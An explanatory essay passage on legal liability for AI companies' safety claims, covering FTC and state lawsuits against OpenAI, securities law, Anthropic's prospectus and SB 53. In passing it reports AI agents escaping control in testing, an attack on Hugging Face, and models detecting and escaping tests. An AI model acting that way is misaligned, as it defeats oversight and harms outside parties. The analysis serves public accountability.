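The FTC is already investigating AI companies. It confirmed the inquiry the day after the signing, and a senior official told ABC News that it covered unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew. When the inquiry became public, the FTC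 had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have already sued under their states' consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

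Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They argue that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe product even though its design put children, among others, in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their child, so these states should find it fairly easy to show that the claims were material. They still have to prove that the claims were misleading. OpenAI says that it has introduced protections for young users and that no system is perfect (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

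Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the eight states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would go far beyond correcting an advertisement, and a judge may well doubt that a consumer protection law allows it.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested frontier models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. California's unfair competition law covers statements likely to deceive the public. But the main victim in July was another company, Hugging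 Face, and OpenAI may argue that people who use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails did not choose it because of its testing procedures. The state's second claim, public nuisance, avoids this difficulty because it depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what it said.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

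California is asking for $2,500 per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was $1,250 per violation, and the court counted roughly 240,000 violations, including individual brochures and other marketing messages.

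### Material statements and puffery

Securities law protects investors, who may care about things that customers ignore. It bans misleading statements about material facts. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits based on puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

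Suppose an AI company tells investors, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." It also says, "We tested every model we released this year for its ability to help build biological weapons," but it skipped the test for one model. The first statement is almost certainly puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court called similar language in the health insurer Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example" of it. The second is a factual claim that the company's own records disprove. Investors would still have to show that the false claim was important, which would be easier if the untested model earned much of the company's revenue.

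If the company had instead written "We will test every model", skipping a test later would not prove that the statement was misleading when the company made it. Investors would need evidence that, at the time, the company did not mean it or knew of a serious obstacle.

Context can also make a general safety claim legally riskier. Investors sued Massey Energy over its safety claims after an explosion killed 29 of its coal miners in 2010. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, partly because Massey had repeatedly backed up those claims with a published accident rate. Boeing's assurance that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane sounds like ordinary boasting, but Boeing gave it after its own review had found a safety problem. Boeing settled, so no court decided whether the assurance was puffery.

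Investors who sue for fraud must normally prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. But a company that sells shares with a materially false prospectus is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Congress has given companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those in an initial public offering.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, appears in it 42 times. But the Los Angeles Times points out that Anthropic also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

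In its prospectus, Anthropic described the danger more mildly than its chief executive had. In September, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus warned of existential risks but gave no date or probability. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, observe that few if any companies have ever warned investors about human extinction.

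Anthropic said in its prospectus that models sometimes notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also called decisions about releasing models judgement calls and said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings protect Anthropic if a safeguard fails later, but they would not protect it if it had described a known failure as a mere possibility, which courts have treated as misleading in other cases. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic did disclose that its models had escaped from tests.

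Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. This is in tension with Amodei's call for a slowdown, but according to Zvi, the company also told investors what Amodei had told the public, that the rest of the industry would have to slow down too. Anthropic later went further than this by delaying a training run on its own, but an investor who felt misled would have had trouble claiming a loss because the shares went up.

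Anthropic's purpose has some legal force because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public good. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public cannot sue even if they think Anthropic has abandoned its purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot control everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

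### Laws that require safety statements

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Anthropic later copied into its draft federal bill. Large developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

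The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It fits frontier safety better than ordinary consumer law does because the state does not have to show that a customer or investor cared about the statement.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
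|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Code signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
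| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A single Californian fine would be small for the company, whereas 3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be almost $1 billion. New York's law also bans false statements. In Europe, signing the code is voluntary and breaking it is not itself an offence. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other developers have to show this another way.

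In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

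California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far, and neither claim in its November lawsuit is brought directly under that law. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack did not trigger any disclosure rule. The attorney general therefore had to rely on older laws that were not written for AI.

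### Why companies may prefer vague promises

All these laws make a specific promise riskier than a vague one. A company worried about being sued can improve its conduct, but it may find it cheaper to have its lawyers rewrite the promise. Unclear wording helped OpenAI answer the Midas Project, because a precise sentence would have left it much less room to argue.

The best evidence that companies react in this way comes from environmental claims. In June 2024 Canada made it easier to penalise companies that could not support such claims with evidence. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, deleted almost everything from its website and blamed the new law. The public lost information, though some of it may have been misleading.

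For AI companies the evidence is weaker. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released a third-level model in May 2025 without doing so. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined the capabilities that would put a model at the fourth level. The original promise also covered tests for early warning signs. But Anthropic loosened it before SB 53 existed, so the law can't have been the reason.

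Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, which looks more suspicious. But the company blamed competition, and even a critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), accepts that explanation. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

Because publication is compulsory, companies cannot avoid liability by saying nothing. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The good-faith exemption also makes it safer to be specific, because a developer that makes an honest mistake has a defence.

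The weakness is that a developer only has to describe its "approach" to each subject, and can do so in general terms. If it has a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, the ban on misleading statements covers that policy, but the duty to follow the framework may not. The EU's code is more demanding, because signatories must define measurable levels of risk and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how much precision it will require.
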